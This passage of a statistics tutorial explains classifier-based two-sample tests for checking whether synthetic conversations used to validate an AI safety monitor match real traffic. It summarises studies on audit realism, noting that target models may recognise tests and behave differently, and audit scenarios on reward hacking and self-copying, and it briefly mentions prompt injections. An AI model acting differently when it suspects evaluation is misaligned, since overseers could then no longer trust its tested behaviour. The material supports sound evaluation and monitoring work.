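If P = Q, every labelling is equally likely, so the true one should rank near the top only by chance. The extra 1 counts the true labelling. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

A permutation test is useful when we replace accuracy with a score whose null distribution is unknown, such as the average log-probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, or the highest accuracy over many cutoffs. In that case we keep the trained classifier and shuffle only the held-out labels, which takes seconds. (For AUROC, a formula exists too. If P = Q and no two scores are tied, AUROC has mean ½ and variance (m + n + 1)/(12mn) for m synthetic and n real held-out examples.)

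Cross-validation splits the data into, say, five parts and trains five classifiers, each tested on the part left out of its training. Every example then serves for both training and testing, so the five results depend on each other and the binomial formula no longer holds. Instead, we have to shuffle the labels before training and retrain all five classifiers for each shuffle. With 199 shuffles plus the true labels, that takes 1,000 training runs.

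### Conference papers and faces

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested the method on text with 5,903 papers from NIPS, a machine learning conference, published between 1988 and 2015. They checked whether the test could distinguish between papers on Bayesian inference, neuroscience, deep learning and learning theory. They held out between 138 and 394 papers, depending on the pair of subjects, and ran 500 trials at a significance level of 1%. The neural network detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs. When both samples contained Bayesian papers, it falsely detected a difference in one of the 500 trials, while the 1% level allows about five. A test based on MMD, computed over all pairs of papers, detected the differences between subjects in 88% to 100% of trials. On photographs of faces with positive and negative expressions, the C2ST detected the difference in 99.7% of trials, and two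 other tests detected it in all of them.

The network's weights also showed which words separate the subjects. The strongest word stems for learning theory included "hilbert", "norm" and "tight", while those for Bayesian inference included "markov", "infer" and "laplac". Papers on different subjects use visibly different words, so telling them apart is easier than telling real users from a generator that imitates them well.

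### A worked example

The company in the running example takes 1,000 synthetic conversations that the generator wrote as harmless and 1,000 conversations from its traffic (all numbers here are invented). It does not label the real conversations, since about 99% of them are harmless. If harmless conversations had the same distribution in both samples, the harmful 1% could raise the best possible classifier's accuracy from 0.5 to only 0.505.

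The company sets aside 500 conversations of each kind and trains a logistic regression on the rest. The model adds up a weight for every word in a text and converts the sum into a probability. It correctly classifies 290 of the held-out real conversations and 266 of the synthetic ones, for a total of 556 out of 1,000. Chance would give about 500, with a standard deviation of √(1,000/4), or 15.8. The result is 3.5 standard deviations above chance, and the binomial p-value is about 0.0002. As a check, the company shuffles the held-out labels 9,999 times. Two of the shuffles reach 556, which gives a p-value of 3/10,000. The company rejects the null hypothesis, but the measured difference is small. Michel and Näf's lower bound on the total variation distance is 0.06.

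Next, the company sorts the held-out conversations by f(z) and reads those at both ends. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend this because the confident predictions show where the distributions differ. Of the 20 conversations with the highest probability of being real, 13 contain a pasted error message and 4 open with a complaint about an earlier answer. Of the 20 with the lowest, 15 open with a sentence explaining who the user is and what they need. The real conversations that the classifier confidently labeled synthetic mostly come from users who write tidy paragraphs, a part of the traffic that the generator already imitates well.

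The company can test the explanation these readings suggest. It collects fresh conversations of both kinds, deletes pasted error messages and introductory sentences, and repeats the procedure. The conversations have to be fresh because the company chose what to delete after reading the first held-out set. The accuracy is now 0.52, with a p-value of 0.11. The deleted passages probably accounted for much of the difference, though a result this close to chance doesn't rule out other differences.

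### Preparing the text

The result of a test depends heavily on how the data is represented, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab found when they compared photographs with images from generative adversarial networks, an early type of image generator. On raw pixels, every test separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns. The researchers could rank the generators once they ran the tests on features from a network trained on natural photographs. For a monitor, the equivalent features are its own embeddings or activations, but word counts are also worth testing because the classifier's weight on each word is easy to interpret.

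In text, formatting can have the same effect as the checkerboard patterns. Chat logs may contain role names or stray HTML, while a generator may produce curly quotation marks and neat bullet points. Like a timestamp, any of these can let the classifier separate the samples perfectly and hide other differences. Both samples should therefore go through the same cleaning code, which should keep anything the evaluator reads in deployment. If Google DeepMind had cut all prompts to the same length before comparing them, it would have removed the length shift that ruined its probes.

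Accuracy is misleading when the two samples differ in size. If a company has 92,000 real conversations and 8,000 synthetic ones, a classifier that always answers "real" is right 92% of the time. Using a random sample of 8,000 real conversations instead brings chance accuracy back to 50%.

Some conversations are also closely related. One user may send thirty similar requests, and a generator may turn one situation into many variants, as GPT-4o did for McKenzie and colleagues. If some of these related conversations are in the training set and the rest are in the held-out set, the classifier can score well by recognising the user or situation. High accuracy then doesn't show that users in general write differently from the generator. To prevent this, we remove near-duplicates and keep all conversations from one user, and all variants of one situation, on the same side of the split.

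Even after a correct split, ten near-copies in the held-out set provide little more evidence than one conversation. If the 1,000 held-out conversations in the example above were 100 such groups of ten, the standard deviation of the accuracy would be about 0.05 instead of 0.016, and the result of 0.556 would be only 1.1 standard deviations above chance. The simplest remedy is to keep one conversation per user and one per situation.

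### Comparing within a class

The company compared harmless conversations with harmless ones because, on the pooled data, a domain classifier could be right 74.5% of the time just by detecting harm, as in the previous section. Its accuracy would then be little evidence of how the generator's writing differs from that of real users.

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes an example of this at JPMorgan Chase, where language models generate training data for guardrails, which are small models that screen a chatbot's input. A generator writes harmful queries. A discriminator receives one of these and one real query, which is always harmless, then decides which is synthetic and explains why. An optimizer then rewrites the generator's prompt to make the next queries harder to recognise as synthetic.

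The discriminator's original instructions were to judge samples only on language patterns, coherence and similar features. Lakara and colleagues then tried optimising this prompt along with the generator's. In the first revision, the discriminator was already a "content safety expert" deciding which sample was "real (safe)" and which was "synthetic (harmful/unsafe)". Later revisions added detail but still equated real with safe and synthetic with harmful, so the team froze the discriminator's prompt.

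Freezing the prompt stops the drift but doesn't remove its cause, which is in the data. All of the synthetic queries are harmful and none of the deployment queries are, so a discriminator can still use harm to tell them apart, whatever its instructions are. Adding harmless synthetic queries to the comparison would make harm a less reliable sign of origin.

The guardrail can make the reverse mistake. Its harmless training queries are real and its harmful ones are synthetic, so it might learn to detect synthetic text instead of harm. The test sets of Lakara and colleagues allow a rough check because they contain only real queries with human labels. A guardrail that had learned only to detect synthetic text would label all of these safe. The team reports macro F1, the average across both classes of the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On the test set for off-topic queries, which has 154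 safe and 46 unsafe queries, labelling everything safe gives a macro F1 of 0.44. A guardrail trained on queries from a single pass of the generator scored only 0.45, while one trained on the output of the full pipeline scored 0.66. On prompt injections (inputs that try to override a model's instructions), labelling everything safe gives 0.45, and the two guardrails scored 0.86 and 0.92, so both had clearly learned more than how to detect synthetic text.

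Comparing synthetic harmful conversations with real ones is harder, because random sampling finds few real examples. Conversations the monitor flagged would be easier to collect, but they would be a biased sample. The monitor flags conversations that resemble the synthetic harmful ones, so the test would tend to understate the gap.

### A small GPT-2 as the domain classifier

In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) built a domain classifier for text that takes little enough compute to retrain for every comparison. They wanted to test whether a developer had trained a language model on a given author's texts. Their method compares the model's behaviour on those texts with its behaviour on texts it has never seen, and it works only if both sets have the same distribution. Authors rarely have suitable unseen texts, so the team generated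 them and used the domain classifier to check how closely they matched the author's own.

Zhao and colleagues used a classifier with the GPT-2 architecture, reduced to two transformer blocks to limit overfitting. They trained it from scratch so that no earlier training data could influence it. In their main experiments, they trained it on 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic texts and measured its AUROC on another 1,000 of each. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on word counts.

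| Source of the synthetic texts | AUROC with word counts | AUROC with the small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 paraphrases of real texts | 0.762 | 0.990 |
| GPT-4 completions of truncated texts | 0.792 | 0.992 |
| A generator optimised to prefer natural text | 0.502 | 0.589 |
| A generator fine-tuned on the author's texts, which continues short passages | 0.500 | 0.522 |

GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover", which is enough for a word-count classifier to tell its text from real text. Optimising for natural text removed the differences in word frequency, but the small GPT-2, which also uses word order, still found others. Most synthetic training sets for monitors come from a prompted model, like those in the first two rows of the table, so a transformer will probably separate them from real traffic almost perfectly. The company then learns more from reading the examples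 the classifier is most confident about than from the AUROC.

With 1,000 test examples of each kind, the standard deviation of AUROC under the null hypothesis is 0.013, so the value of 0.522 is only 1.7 standard deviations above chance. The team also compared six classifiers, from a small sentence-embedding model to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The two-block GPT-2 had the highest AUROC, 0.533, but all six scored between 0.508 and 0.533, and with this much noise the order could easily be luck. The difference in training time is much clearer, as Llama scored 0.532 but took 130 times as long to train as the two-block GPT-2.

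Zhao and colleagues also compared real texts with real texts. They shuffled one blogger's posts, divided them at random, and cut several sequences from each post. Both sets of posts therefore came from the same distribution, yet the AUROC was 0.520 with five sequences per post and 0.586 with 25. They attribute this to each post having its own subject and vocabulary. This can help a classifier on unseen sequences from posts it was trained on, but the average AUROC on entirely new posts would be 0.5. The difference between the two sets is a real problem for dataset inference, because that method compares those particular texts. A company that wants to know about its future traffic should keep all of a user's texts on the same side of the classifier's train-test split.

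### Language models as judges of realism

A large language model can also act as the discriminator without being trained for the task. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) does this for Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing language models. In a Petri audit, an auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user, and simulates the results of the software tools the target model calls. The transcript is synthetic, and a target that recognises a test may behave differently than in deployment. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge model ranks an audit transcript as more realistic than a real one. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

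In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used the same prompt to test two ways of making audits more realistic. The judge, an instance of the target model, was given two transcripts, told that one came from a test and the other from a real user, and asked to rank them by realism. The team compared each audit with 40 real transcripts and balanced which appeared first. Half of the real transcripts came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and involved misuse or users in unusual or vulnerable situations. The other half were research fellows' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

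The win rate w is 50% when the judge cannot tell the two kinds apart and 0% when it always can. The judge's accuracy on pairs is 1 − w. AUROC is also an accuracy on pairs, so the inequality from the previous section gives TV ≥ 1 − √(2w).

In the first technique, critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each action. An instance of the target model criticises every draft twice, the auditor revises it, and the target model picks the version that looks most like deployment. The second technique, DISH, runs the target inside a real coding harness such as Claude Code, so its system prompt and tool definitions match deployment. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested critique refinement on up to 149 scenarios of all kinds and DISH on 24 coding scenarios.

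| Target and judge | All scenarios, standard audit | All scenarios, critique refinement | Coding scenarios, standard audit | Coding scenarios, DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both techniques raised the win rate for every model in the table, but for DISH only the gains on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. Even the best win rate is far below 50%, so the judges could still usually pick out the audit.

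In a separate experiment, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked standard audits above real transcripts 66% of the time, and critique refinement raised this win rate to 83%. As a measure of the gap between two distributions, the increase indicates a larger gap, because 83% is further from chance than 66%, although Ahlqvist and colleagues count it as a gain in realism. A trained domain classifier learns from labels which kind of text is real, whereas an untrained judge relies on prior assumptions about real text and can be consistently wrong. A test based on such a judge should therefore be two-sided, so that a very high win rate also counts as evidence of a difference.

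An untrained judge needs no training set, so it suits cases with few real examples. Suppose the company shows a judge 20 pairs, none of which share a conversation, and it judges 16 of them correctly. The two-sided binomial p-value is 0.012, which is valid only if the pairs don't overlap. In the study, 40 real transcripts each appeared in over a hundred comparisons, so a binomial p-value over all comparisons would overstate the evidence.

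Ahlqvist and colleagues checked whether superficial features of the transcripts could explain their results. The judge reads each transcript as JSON, a text format with named fields. For the Claude models, the team tried placing the conversation before the system prompt and tool definitions, and then after them. The order changed the win rates, especially for Claude Opus 4.7, but transcripts from DISH generally remained ahead of those from standard audits. Win rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both present their transcripts the same way.

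The team also removed the scaffold text, meaning the system prompts, tool definitions and automatic reminders. DISH supplies real scaffold text, so its audits might look realistic for that reason alone. For most models, the improvement remained. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it disappeared, and DISH's win rate against the WildChat transcripts fell below that of standard audits. The apparent realism for this model came from the scaffold text.

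Another concern is that critique refinement optimises the transcript against an instance of the model that later judges it. To test this, the team had GPT-5.5 judge the coding audits of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5. The win rates changed, but each technique still beat the standard audits, and combining the techniques worked best.

Most audit scenarios involve dramatic situations that are rare in ordinary use, such as a chance for the model to copy itself elsewhere, so a judge could detect an audit by its subject. A domain classifier on pooled data could detect harm in much the same way. To hold the subject fixed, the researchers started audits from the first message of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Neither technique alone brought the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%, so a large part of the gap comes from the simulated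 environment.

The judge's preferences in the same experiment were inconsistent. With Opus 4.7 as the target, averaged over five set-ups, the judge preferred DISH audits to the original sessions 13.6% of the time and standard audits to the original sessions 15.8% of the time. Yet it preferred DISH audits to standard audits 59.2% of the time. In 13 of 250 cases, its preferences on a single task formed a cycle, with the standard audit preferred to the original session, the original to the DISH audit, and the DISH audit to the standard one. A judge that gave each transcript a single realism score would not produce such cycles, so a ranking of generators by win rate can depend on which texts they are compared with.

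## Statistical power and the number of examples needed

When the company in the running example repeated its test on cleaned conversations, the domain classifier's accuracy on 1,000 held-out examples was 0.52, too close to chance to reject the null hypothesis. This result is more reassuring if the test had high power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. Power depends on how many examples we hold out, how much the classifier has learned from the rest, and which score we compute from its predictions.

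### The power formula

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximation that follows from two normal distributions. Let n be the number of held-out examples, real and synthetic together, and let ½ + ε be the true accuracy of the trained classifier. As in the previous section, the held-out accuracy has mean ½ and variance 1/(4n) if P = Q, so the test rejects the null hypothesis when the accuracy exceeds

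½ + z/(2√n)

where z is the normal quantile for the significance level (1.645 at 5%). If P ≠ Q, the held-out accuracy has mean ½ + ε. Each prediction is right with probability ½ + ε and wrong with probability ½ − ε, so its variance is the product of the two, ¼ − ε², and the accuracy has variance (¼ − ε²)/n. The power is the probability that a normal variable with this mean and variance lands above the threshold:

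power = Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. Some conversations are easier to classify than others, and the formula replaces their different chances of a correct prediction with the average. This can only overstate the variance.

Solving for n gives the number of held-out examples for a chosen power:

n = ( (z/2 + w·√(¼ − ε²)) / ε )²

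where w is 0.842 for 80% power and 1.645 for 95%. At the 5% significance level, the results are as follows.

| True accuracy | ε | TV is at least | n for 80% power | n for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 153 | 266 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 617 | 1,077 |
| 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 3,863 | 6,759 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 15,455 | 27,051 |

For 80% power, n is about 1.55/ε², so halving the effect size quadruples the number of examples needed. A stricter significance level also requires more examples. Detecting an accuracy of 0.55 takes 1,001 held-out examples at the 1% level, compared with 617 at the 5% level. These figures are for independent conversations and a single test, so they don't apply to a test that a company repeats every week.

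If the true accuracy on the cleaned conversations were 0.52, a test with 1,000 held-out examples would detect the difference only 35% of the time. The test would have 80% power only if the true accuracy were at least 0.539. The company's failure to reject the null hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that cleaning removed the whole difference.

Detecting a large difference takes very few examples. In the previous section, a small GPT-2 separated GPT-4's paraphrases from real text with an AUROC of 0.99. If the classifier's scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both samples, this corresponds to an accuracy of 95%, and ten held-out examples are enough. The test rejects when at least nine of the ten predictions are right, which happens 1% of the time by chance and 91% of the time at 95% accuracy. Sample size becomes a concern when the difference is subtle, for example when the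 generator was fine-tuned on real traffic or when only 1% of the traffic is new. In the second case, even the best possible classifier would need about 62,000 held-out examples.

### How accuracy depends on the training examples

The power formula takes ε as given, but ε depends on the trained classifier. A classifier with little training data can have an accuracy near one half even when the distributions differ a lot. For one simple classifier, we can calculate how much limited training data lowers accuracy.

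*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) analyses Fisher's linear discriminant. Suppose each conversation is a list of d numbers, such as an embedding, and both samples are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix but different means. Let ρ be the distance between the two means after the coordinates are rescaled to be uncorrelated, each with variance 1. In these coordinates, the best possible classifier projects each conversation onto the line through the two means and checks which mean is closer. Its accuracy is Φ(ρ/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

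The discriminant has to estimate the direction of that line from m training examples of each kind. The estimated difference between the means is the true difference plus noise. In each coordinate the noise has variance 2/m, so over d coordinates it adds about 2d/m to the squared length of the estimate, which becomes ρ² + 2d/m. Projected onto this noisy direction, the two means are only about ρ²/√(ρ² + 2d/m) apart, and so

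accuracy ≈ Φ( ρ² / (2·√(ρ² + 2d/m)) )

With ρ = 1, the best possible accuracy is 69%. In 1,000 dimensions, the discriminant has an accuracy of about 53% after training on 50 examples of each kind, 59% after 500, and 66% after 5,000. For 80% power, the company would need about 1,600 held-out examples at 53% accuracy and about 195 at 59%. Increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 examples in total therefore reduces the number of held-out examples needed by about 1,400. The calculation assumes we know the covariance matrix, and estimating it would add noise.

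The formula depends on the number of dimensions and training examples only through the ratio d/m. A representation with 10 coordinates that preserved the whole difference between the means would give 66% after 50 examples of each kind, the same as 1,000 coordinates and 5,000 examples. This is the statistical argument for running the test on a compact representation, though the discarded coordinates may contain the difference.

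### How to split the data

Each training example leaves one fewer for the held-out set. Suppose the company has 500 synthetic and 500 real conversations in total, again with 1,000 dimensions and ρ = 1. Combining the two formulas gives the following.

| Training examples | Held-out examples | Expected accuracy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 53.1% | 59% |
| 200 | 800 | 54.3% | 79% |
| 500 | 500 | 56.6% | 91% |
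| 800 | 200 | 58.1% | 74% |
| 900 | 100 | 58.5% | 52% |

The common 80/20 split between training and test data has noticeably lower power than an even split, although it produces a better classifier. When 2d/m is much larger than ρ², ε in the accuracy formula is proportional to the square root of the number of training examples. Power depends on ε times the square root of the number of held-out examples, so for a fixed total it is highest when the two numbers are equal. Kim and colleagues prove that an even split maximises power for weak signals when the samples are of equal size and the covariance is known, but nobody has established whether this holds when the covariance has to be estimated.

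An even split wastes examples once the classifier has stopped improving. If a word-count model needs only 200 examples to learn that the generator overuses "moreover", the rest are better held out. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a flexible classifier can find complicated patterns that a simple one misses, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer examples for the held-out set. In their experiments, adding hidden units to the neural network or using fewer neighbours in the nearest-neighbour classifier brought no significant improvement.

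Synthetic examples are usually much cheaper than real ones, so the held-out set can contain extra synthetic conversations. To keep chance at one half, we average the accuracy on real conversations and the accuracy on synthetic ones. With m synthetic and n real held-out examples, the average is as precise as the ordinary accuracy on a balanced set of

4mn/(m + n)

examples. For 500 real and 500 synthetic conversations, this is 1,000. With 5,000 synthetic conversations it rises to 1,818, and no number of synthetic conversations can bring it above 2,000, which is four times the number of real ones. The training set should stay balanced, because in many dimensions a linear discriminant trained on unequal samples makes more errors on the smaller one.

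### Testing the means directly

If two samples differ in their means, we can test the means without training a classifier. Hotelling's T² test, from 1931, extends the t-test to several dimensions. It computes

T² = (x̄ − ȳ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − ȳ)

where x̄ and ȳ are the average embeddings of the two samples and S is their pooled covariance matrix. No data have to be held out. Statisticians have argued since 2016 about how much power one loses by using a classifier's accuracy instead.

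Kim and colleagues calculated both powers for weak signals in many dimensions. With N examples in total, half of each kind, and an even split between training and testing, they are approximately

Hotelling: Φ( −z + Nρ²/√(32d) )

accuracy: Φ( −z + Nρ²/√(32πd) )

where both tests use the true covariance matrix. The case for accuracy is that the two expressions have the same form. Either test needs a number of examples proportional to √d/ρ², and no test of the means can improve on this rate. With 100 times as many dimensions, both need 10 times as many examples. Learning to classify well is harder, because by the formula for the discriminant's accuracy, the number of training examples has to grow in proportion to d. A test can therefore have high power while the classifier inside it is hardly better than guessing. For some broader families of distributions, including discrete ones and smooth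 densities, suitable accuracy tests also come close to the smallest possible number of examples.

The accuracy test needs √π (about 1.77) times as many examples as Hotelling's test. If 1,000 conversations are enough for Hotelling's test, the accuracy test needs about 1,770. Holding out half of the data accounts for a factor of √2 (about 1.41). Counting only whether each prediction is right, instead of averaging the classifier's scores, accounts for the remaining factor of √(π/2) (about 1.25).

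*Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2017) inferred from the 2016 preprint of the same analysis that the accuracy test needs at least 6.3 times as many examples. That figure is out of date, because the version of the analysis published in 2021 explicitly derives a factor of 1.77. Even a factor of 1.77 matters to a company with only a few hundred real conversations.

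Rosenblatt and colleagues also compared the tests by simulation. They focused on neuroscience, where researchers often train a classifier to predict from brain activity which sound a person heard, and infer from above-chance accuracy that a brain region responds differently to the sounds. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each size of difference between the means. Each dataset had 40 examples in 23 dimensions, and the means differed by the same amount in every coordinate. Tests of the means had more power than tests based on the accuracy of linear classifiers, most clearly for differences of intermediate size. The most powerful tests were variants of Hotelling's test designed for many dimensions.

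These comparisons favour Hotelling's test because the distributions differ only in their means. If the means are equal, the test has almost no power, however large the other differences are. In the politeness example from the section on distances, synthetic and real users have the same average, so no test of the means would find the difference, but a flexible classifier could. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested a similar case by comparing a normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails, after scaling both to mean 0 and variance 1. A rank test for a shift in location made the most errors. The Kuiper test, which works only on one-dimensional data, performed best, and the neural-network C2ST came close.

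Kim and colleagues also extended their analysis to a family of distributions that includes Student's t, and the accuracy test became more efficient relative to the test of the means as the tails became heavier. A few extreme embeddings can shift a mean substantially, but each contributes only one right or wrong prediction to the accuracy.

Hotelling's test also requires more examples than dimensions. Kim and colleagues show that it is optimal when there are far more examples than dimensions. Its power falls as the number of dimensions approaches the number of examples, and beyond that point the covariance matrix S has no inverse, so the test is undefined. A company with 1,000 conversations and 4,000-coordinate activation vectors therefore cannot use it. One replacement drops the covariance matrix and uses the distance between the averages, while another keeps only the variance of each coordinate.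 A classifier that simplifies the covariance in the same way still needs 1.77 times as many examples as the corresponding test.

### What accuracy discards

A domain classifier gives each conversation a probability of being real, but its accuracy depends only on whether that probability is on the correct side of one half. A real conversation given a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one given 0.99. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that right-or-wrong results can have high variance, and that their argument extends to continuous scores.

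We can calculate how many extra examples a test of accuracy needs if we assume that the classifier's scores are normally distributed, with equal variance but different means in the two samples. If the accuracy is 0.55, the table above shows that the test needs 617 held-out examples for 80% power. The corresponding AUROC is 0.57, and a test based on it needs only 415 for the same power. Comparing the average score of the real conversations with that of the synthetic ones takes 392. All three tests use the same classifier and the same held-out examples.

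AUROC has nearly as much power as the comparison of averages because it is a rescaled version of the Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic, a standard test. Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a relative efficiency of 1.04 for the t-test compared with this test on normal data. AUROC is also less affected by a few extreme scores, since it uses only the order of the scores. A company that has already trained a domain classifier can switch from accuracy to AUROC without retraining it.

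Even AUROC needs a large held-out set to detect a small difference. The best generator that Zhao and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.522 on 2,000 held-out texts. If the true AUROC were 0.522, a test at the 5% level with that many texts would detect the difference only about 52% of the time.

Testing scores instead of accuracy is also closer to Friedman's original proposal, which was to train a classifier on all the data, score every example with it, and compare the two samples' scores with a one-dimensional test. Scores on training examples are biased towards the correct labels, so the usual p-values are wrong, and getting valid ones requires shuffling the labels and retraining. Scoring held-out examples instead makes the usual p-values valid.

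A small held-out set also reduces power because accuracy can take only a few values. With 20 held-out examples, 14 correct predictions give a p-value of 0.058 and 15 give 0.021. A test at the 5% level therefore requires at least 15 correct predictions, and its actual false positive rate is 2.1%. If the classifier's true accuracy is 70%, this test has 42% power, while a test with a false positive rate of exactly 5% would have 57%. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe a way to recover the lost power by rejecting the null hypothesis at random in the borderline case, here with a probability of 79% when exactly 14 predictions are correct. But two analysts with the same data could then reach opposite conclusions. A continuous score avoids the problem because it has almost no ties.

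The loss of power shrinks as the held-out set grows, but it is still noticeable at the sizes in the table. With 153 held-out examples, the exact binomial test rejects the null hypothesis when at least 88 predictions are correct, which gives a false positive rate of 3.8%. Its power at an accuracy of 0.60 is about 76%, compared with the 80% that the formula gives.

Measuring accuracy on the training set would avoid holding out data, but the test would have almost no power. Suppose the company trains a logistic regression with 5,000 word weights on 1,000 conversations. With more weights than conversations, the model can typically fit any labels perfectly, so its training accuracy is 1 for the true labels and for every shuffle of them. Because every shuffle scores as high as the true labels, the permutation p-value is 1 however much the samples differ. Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that,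 for a fixed effect size, the power of this test tends to zero as the number of dimensions grows.

Cross-validation avoids this failure and still uses all of the data. For evaluating a particular classifier, Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend the leave-one-out bootstrap instead of cross-validation. The bootstrap trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and tests each one on the examples left out of its resample. Each example then contributes an average over many predictions instead of a single right or wrong prediction.

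### The regression test

Kim, Lee and Lei (2018), in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, propose a test that never converts the probabilities into predictions. Let m(x) be the probability that conversation x is real, given its text, and let π be the share of real conversations in the pooled data. If P = Q, then m(x) = π for every x. The test estimates m with any regression method and computes the average squared deviation over all N examples:

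T = (1/N) · Σᵢ ( m̂(xᵢ) − π )²

It then shuffles the labels, fits the regression again, and recomputes T, repeating this many times to obtain a p-value.

With balanced samples, T estimates a quantity closely related to accuracy. The best possible domain classifier has an accuracy of ½ plus the average of |m(x) − ½|, and the regression test squares this deviation instead of taking its absolute value. The gain in power comes from the estimation, which neither rounds the probabilities nor sets data aside. Kim, Lee and Lei prove that when the regression method is Fisher's linear discriminant, the test has the same power as Hotelling's against small differences in the means. The factor of 1.77 therefore comes from how the accuracy test uses the classifier, rather than from the classifier itself.

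For other regression methods, Kim, Lee and Lei relate the power to the error of the estimate m̂, so a method that predicts the probabilities well also gives a powerful test. The choice of method matters more here than in a test with held-out data, because a model flexible enough to memorise the labels would return probabilities of 0 and 1 for every shuffle, making T as useless as training accuracy. As with cross-validation, the company also has to retrain the model for every shuffle, which is easy for logistic regression but slow for a transformer.

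The same approach can also show where two datasets differ. Kim, Lee and Lei compute (m̂(x) − π)² at chosen points, obtain a p-value for each point from the shuffles, and correct for the number of points tested. They applied this to galaxies, describing their shapes with seven measurements and using random forests to compare galaxies that form many stars with galaxies that form few. The test identified the shapes for which one group was significantly more common than the other. A company could run the same test on its conversations. In the worked example, the company noticed the pasted error messages only by reading. The local test would add a p-value for the claim that a given kind of conversation is over- or underrepresented in the synthetic data.

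### Learned kernels

The average score of a domain classifier is also connected to the maximum mean discrepancy. Let f(x) be the classifier's score, and define the similarity of two conversations as k(x, y) = f(x)·f(y). Substituting this into the formula for MMD² gives

MMD² = ( E[f(x)] − E[f(y)] )²

where x comes from P and y from Q. A comparison of average scores is therefore an MMD test with a kernel that the classifier has learned. If f is 1 when the classifier predicts "real" and 0 otherwise, the right-hand side is (Q(A) − P(A))², with A the set of conversations predicted to be real, and we are back at accuracy.

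This kernel describes each conversation with a single number. A deep kernel instead uses a neural network to turn each conversation into an embedding, then applies a kernel, such as a Gaussian, to the embeddings. We train the network on one part of the data to make the estimated MMD² large relative to its standard deviation, which increases the power, and then run a permutation test on the held-out part. A deep kernel can detect differences that no single score captures well, such as several clusters that changed in different ways. As with a C2ST, training the network leaves fewer examples for the test.

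### Choosing a test

If the company suspects a particular difference, it should test for that difference alone. For example, if it suspects that real conversations are longer than synthetic ones, a rank test on length is more powerful than any classifier that has to learn from thousands of features that length matters. Kim and colleagues also recommend a targeted test when data are scarce or have little structure, provided that one can specify the difference in advance and a powerful test for it exists. They recommend classification accuracy, for example with a neural network or a random forest, when data are abundant or highly structured and nobody can say beforehand what the difference will look like.

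Conversations are highly structured, but real ones may be scarce. With a few hundred real conversations, it is reasonable to embed them with an existing model and run a permutation test on the distance between the average embeddings, or on MMD if the difference may not be in the averages. Neither test requires a training set. For MMD, comparing all pairs is worth the extra computation. On the conference papers in the previous section, the full version detected the differences in at least 88% of trials, while a faster version that uses only some of the pairs detected them in 24% to 97%.

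With several thousand real conversations, the company has enough data to train a domain classifier on the text itself, which may find differences in wording and format that an embedding omits. It should compute the p-value from either the AUROC or the average score on held-out data, and choose between them before looking at the held-out results. It should also report the held-out accuracy, which gives a simple lower bound on the total variation distance.

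The company can measure the power of a transformer-based test on real text, which none of the formulas above gives. It randomly divides its synthetic conversations into two halves, inserts a known change into one half, such as an error message in 5% of the conversations, and runs the complete test, including training. It repeats this 200 times with new random divisions. The share of runs in which the test rejects estimates its power against that change, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the power is near 80%. Running the same procedure without the change checks that the false positive rate is close to 5%. If the test rarely detects a change that the company would want to know about, the company needs more real conversations, a more compact representation, or a more specific test.

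## Shifts that the test fails to detect

After cleaning its conversations, the company in the running example measured a domain-classifier accuracy of 0.52 and could not reject the null hypothesis. It might conclude that the monitor, which did well on synthetic data, is safe to use on real traffic. That conclusion depends on all of the following premises.

1. The test had enough examples to detect any new kind of conversation that the monitor could get wrong.
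2. The representation contains every difference that matters, and the domain classifier can learn it.
3. Nobody used the same classifier to select the synthetic data.
4. The logged conversations represent the traffic that the monitor will read.
5. The same conversation deserves the same label in both datasets.
6. Failing to reject means that the difference is small.

Any of them can be false without changing the test result.

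### Rare new kinds of conversation

Suppose 99% of real conversations follow the synthetic distribution and 1% are of a kind the generator never produces, such as requests with hostile instructions hidden in a pasted document. The total variation distance is 0.01, so a classifier can distinguish real from synthetic conversations with an accuracy of at most 0.505. By the power formula, a test of accuracy needs about 61,800 held-out examples for 80% power. With 500 from each side, its power is about 9%, barely above the 5% false positive rate.

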